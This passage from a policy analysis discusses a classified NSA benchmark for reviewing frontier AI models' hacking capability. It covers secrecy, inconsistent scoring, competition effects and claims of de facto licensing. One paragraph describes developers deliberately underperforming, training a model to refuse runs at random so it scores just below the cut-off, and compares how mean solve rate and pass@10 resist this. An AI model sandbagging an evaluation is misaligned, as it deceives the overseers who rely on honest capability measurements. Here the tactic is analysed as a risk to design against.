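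If officials can choose the aggregation rule after seeing the results, they can apply the benchmark inconsistently. In the ten-task example, the same runs met a cut-off under one rule and missed it under another. An agency that had not fixed its rule in advance could designate a company it disliked, clear one it favoured, and defend both decisions with real test results. Tom's Hardware quoted Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Nothing public shows that this has happened with the benchmark, but outsiders could not detect it if it had.

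Secrecy also makes faulty tests harder to find. Outsiders know about the misconfigured router that made UK AISI's hardest range easier only because UK AISI disclosed it. Only people with clearance can find such an error in a classified test, and the developer's engineers may not be among them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government testing body that examined GPT-5.3-Codex, may also have stopped publishing its findings. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that there was a directive to stop, and the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised the reports with the administration. If CAISI has stopped, outsiders have lost results they could have compared with the NSA's verdicts.

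Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out a competition problem. Only large companies have read the rules, and officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows the number of runs and the cut-off can prepare for the test better than a smaller rival that has to guess them.

### Publishing the rule while the tasks stay secret

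The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to the tasks. Suppose the NSA published this rule: "We run each task 20 times with 100 million tokens per run, calculate pass@10, and designate a model that scores at least 50%." Adversaries would not learn which software the tasks attack or which techniques they require, and developers could not train on the answers. Officials would also find it harder to change the rule for one company unnoticed.

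The greatest risk is that a developer would aim just below the cut-off. How easily it could do so depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a model always solves 12 of 20 tasks and never solves the others, for a score of 60%. If the NSA uses the mean solve rate, the developer can lower the score to 48% by training the model to refuse one run in five at random. With pass@10, the same refusals leave the score at 60%, and the model would have to refuse about 84% of its runs to fall below 50%. A rule that gives credit for occasional success is therefore safer to publish. Testers could also remove the refusals or count them as successes, as OpenAI does.

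De Mooy cites a precedent in export controls, where the US government has for decades published thresholds such as encryption key length while keeping its assessment methods classified. The comparison supports publishing the threshold, but companies could not check their own models against it as they can check key length, because they have never seen the tasks. Outsiders would also learn little from a cut-off of 50% without knowing how hard the tasks are.

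The NSA could reduce this problem by publishing the scores of a few older, released models. If one of them scored 35% against a cut-off of 50%, a developer could compare that model with its new one on similar public tasks and estimate roughly how the new model would score. Publishing the range of times that human experts need for the classified tasks would also help. De Mooy suggests using a public screen based on capability or training compute, similar to California's compute threshold, alongside the classified tests.

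The NSA could let outsiders check consistency by publishing the number of successes on each task without describing the task, as in "task 14: 3 of 20". An inspector with clearance would still have to confirm that the tasks worked and that every company faced the same ones. The success counts would reveal which models are best at hacking, so the NSA might delay them until after release or give them only to Congress. There is little security reason to classify the number of runs, the token budget or the aggregation rule, because they would not reveal this.

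### Whether participation is voluntary

The administration presents the framework as cooperation. Section 1 of the order rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and Section 3(c) bars interpreting the section as authority for a licence. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed a mandatory permit without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

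Critics reply that companies cannot realistically refuse. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) describes the classified benchmark and undisclosed thresholds as a gate in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also objects. Nolan quotes him describing a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach.

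Their best evidence comes from the weeks after the order, before the framework was ready. In June, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which took the models off the market for 19 days by De Mooy's count. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the process "almost vibes-based".

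These cases show that the government can stop or narrow a release, and any company deciding whether to join the framework will remember them. There is no clear evidence that the government does this to companies for refusing to join. The export controls rested on a separate legal power, and no developer is publicly known to have declined the review and suffered for it. A source told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", which is a form of pressure but not a licensing requirement. The claim of de facto licensing is therefore plausible but unproven. If it is right, the cut-off and aggregation rule matter far more than the order's text implies, because they would help decide which models need government approval in practice.

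Congress could settle the question by making the review mandatory or by limiting it. The Congressional Research Service lists mandatory testing before release as an option and warns that a voluntary scheme could miss models if major developers decline to take part. Representative Lori Trahan argues that people should be able to see and question the oversight, and her FRONTIER Act would put it in a federal framework under civilian leadership. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats, who won both houses in November, have promised more scrutiny of AI companies. Their approach to AI policy is still unclear.
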